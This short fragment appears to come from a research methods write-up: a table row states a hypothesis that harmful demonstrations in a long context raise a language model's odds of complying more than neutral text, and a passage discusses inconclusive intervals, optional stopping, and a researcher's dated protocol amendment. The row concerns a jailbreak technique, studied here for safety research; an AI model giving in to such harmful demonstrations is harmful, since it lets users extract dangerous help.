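| Long context alone | Harmful demonstrations raise the log-odds of compliance by at least 0.5 more than neutral text of equal length |

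An interval that lies partly inside the margin and partly outside is inconclusive. Collecting more data after seeing such a result raises the risk of a false positive unless the plan allowed for it. Even a frozen plan can be ambiguous, so other changes may be unavoidable. Singh at first interpreted one clause of his own protocol in a way that raised the number of claims resting on too few test items from one to five. He later withdrew that interpretation in a dated amendment, so readers can see both the change and its effect.
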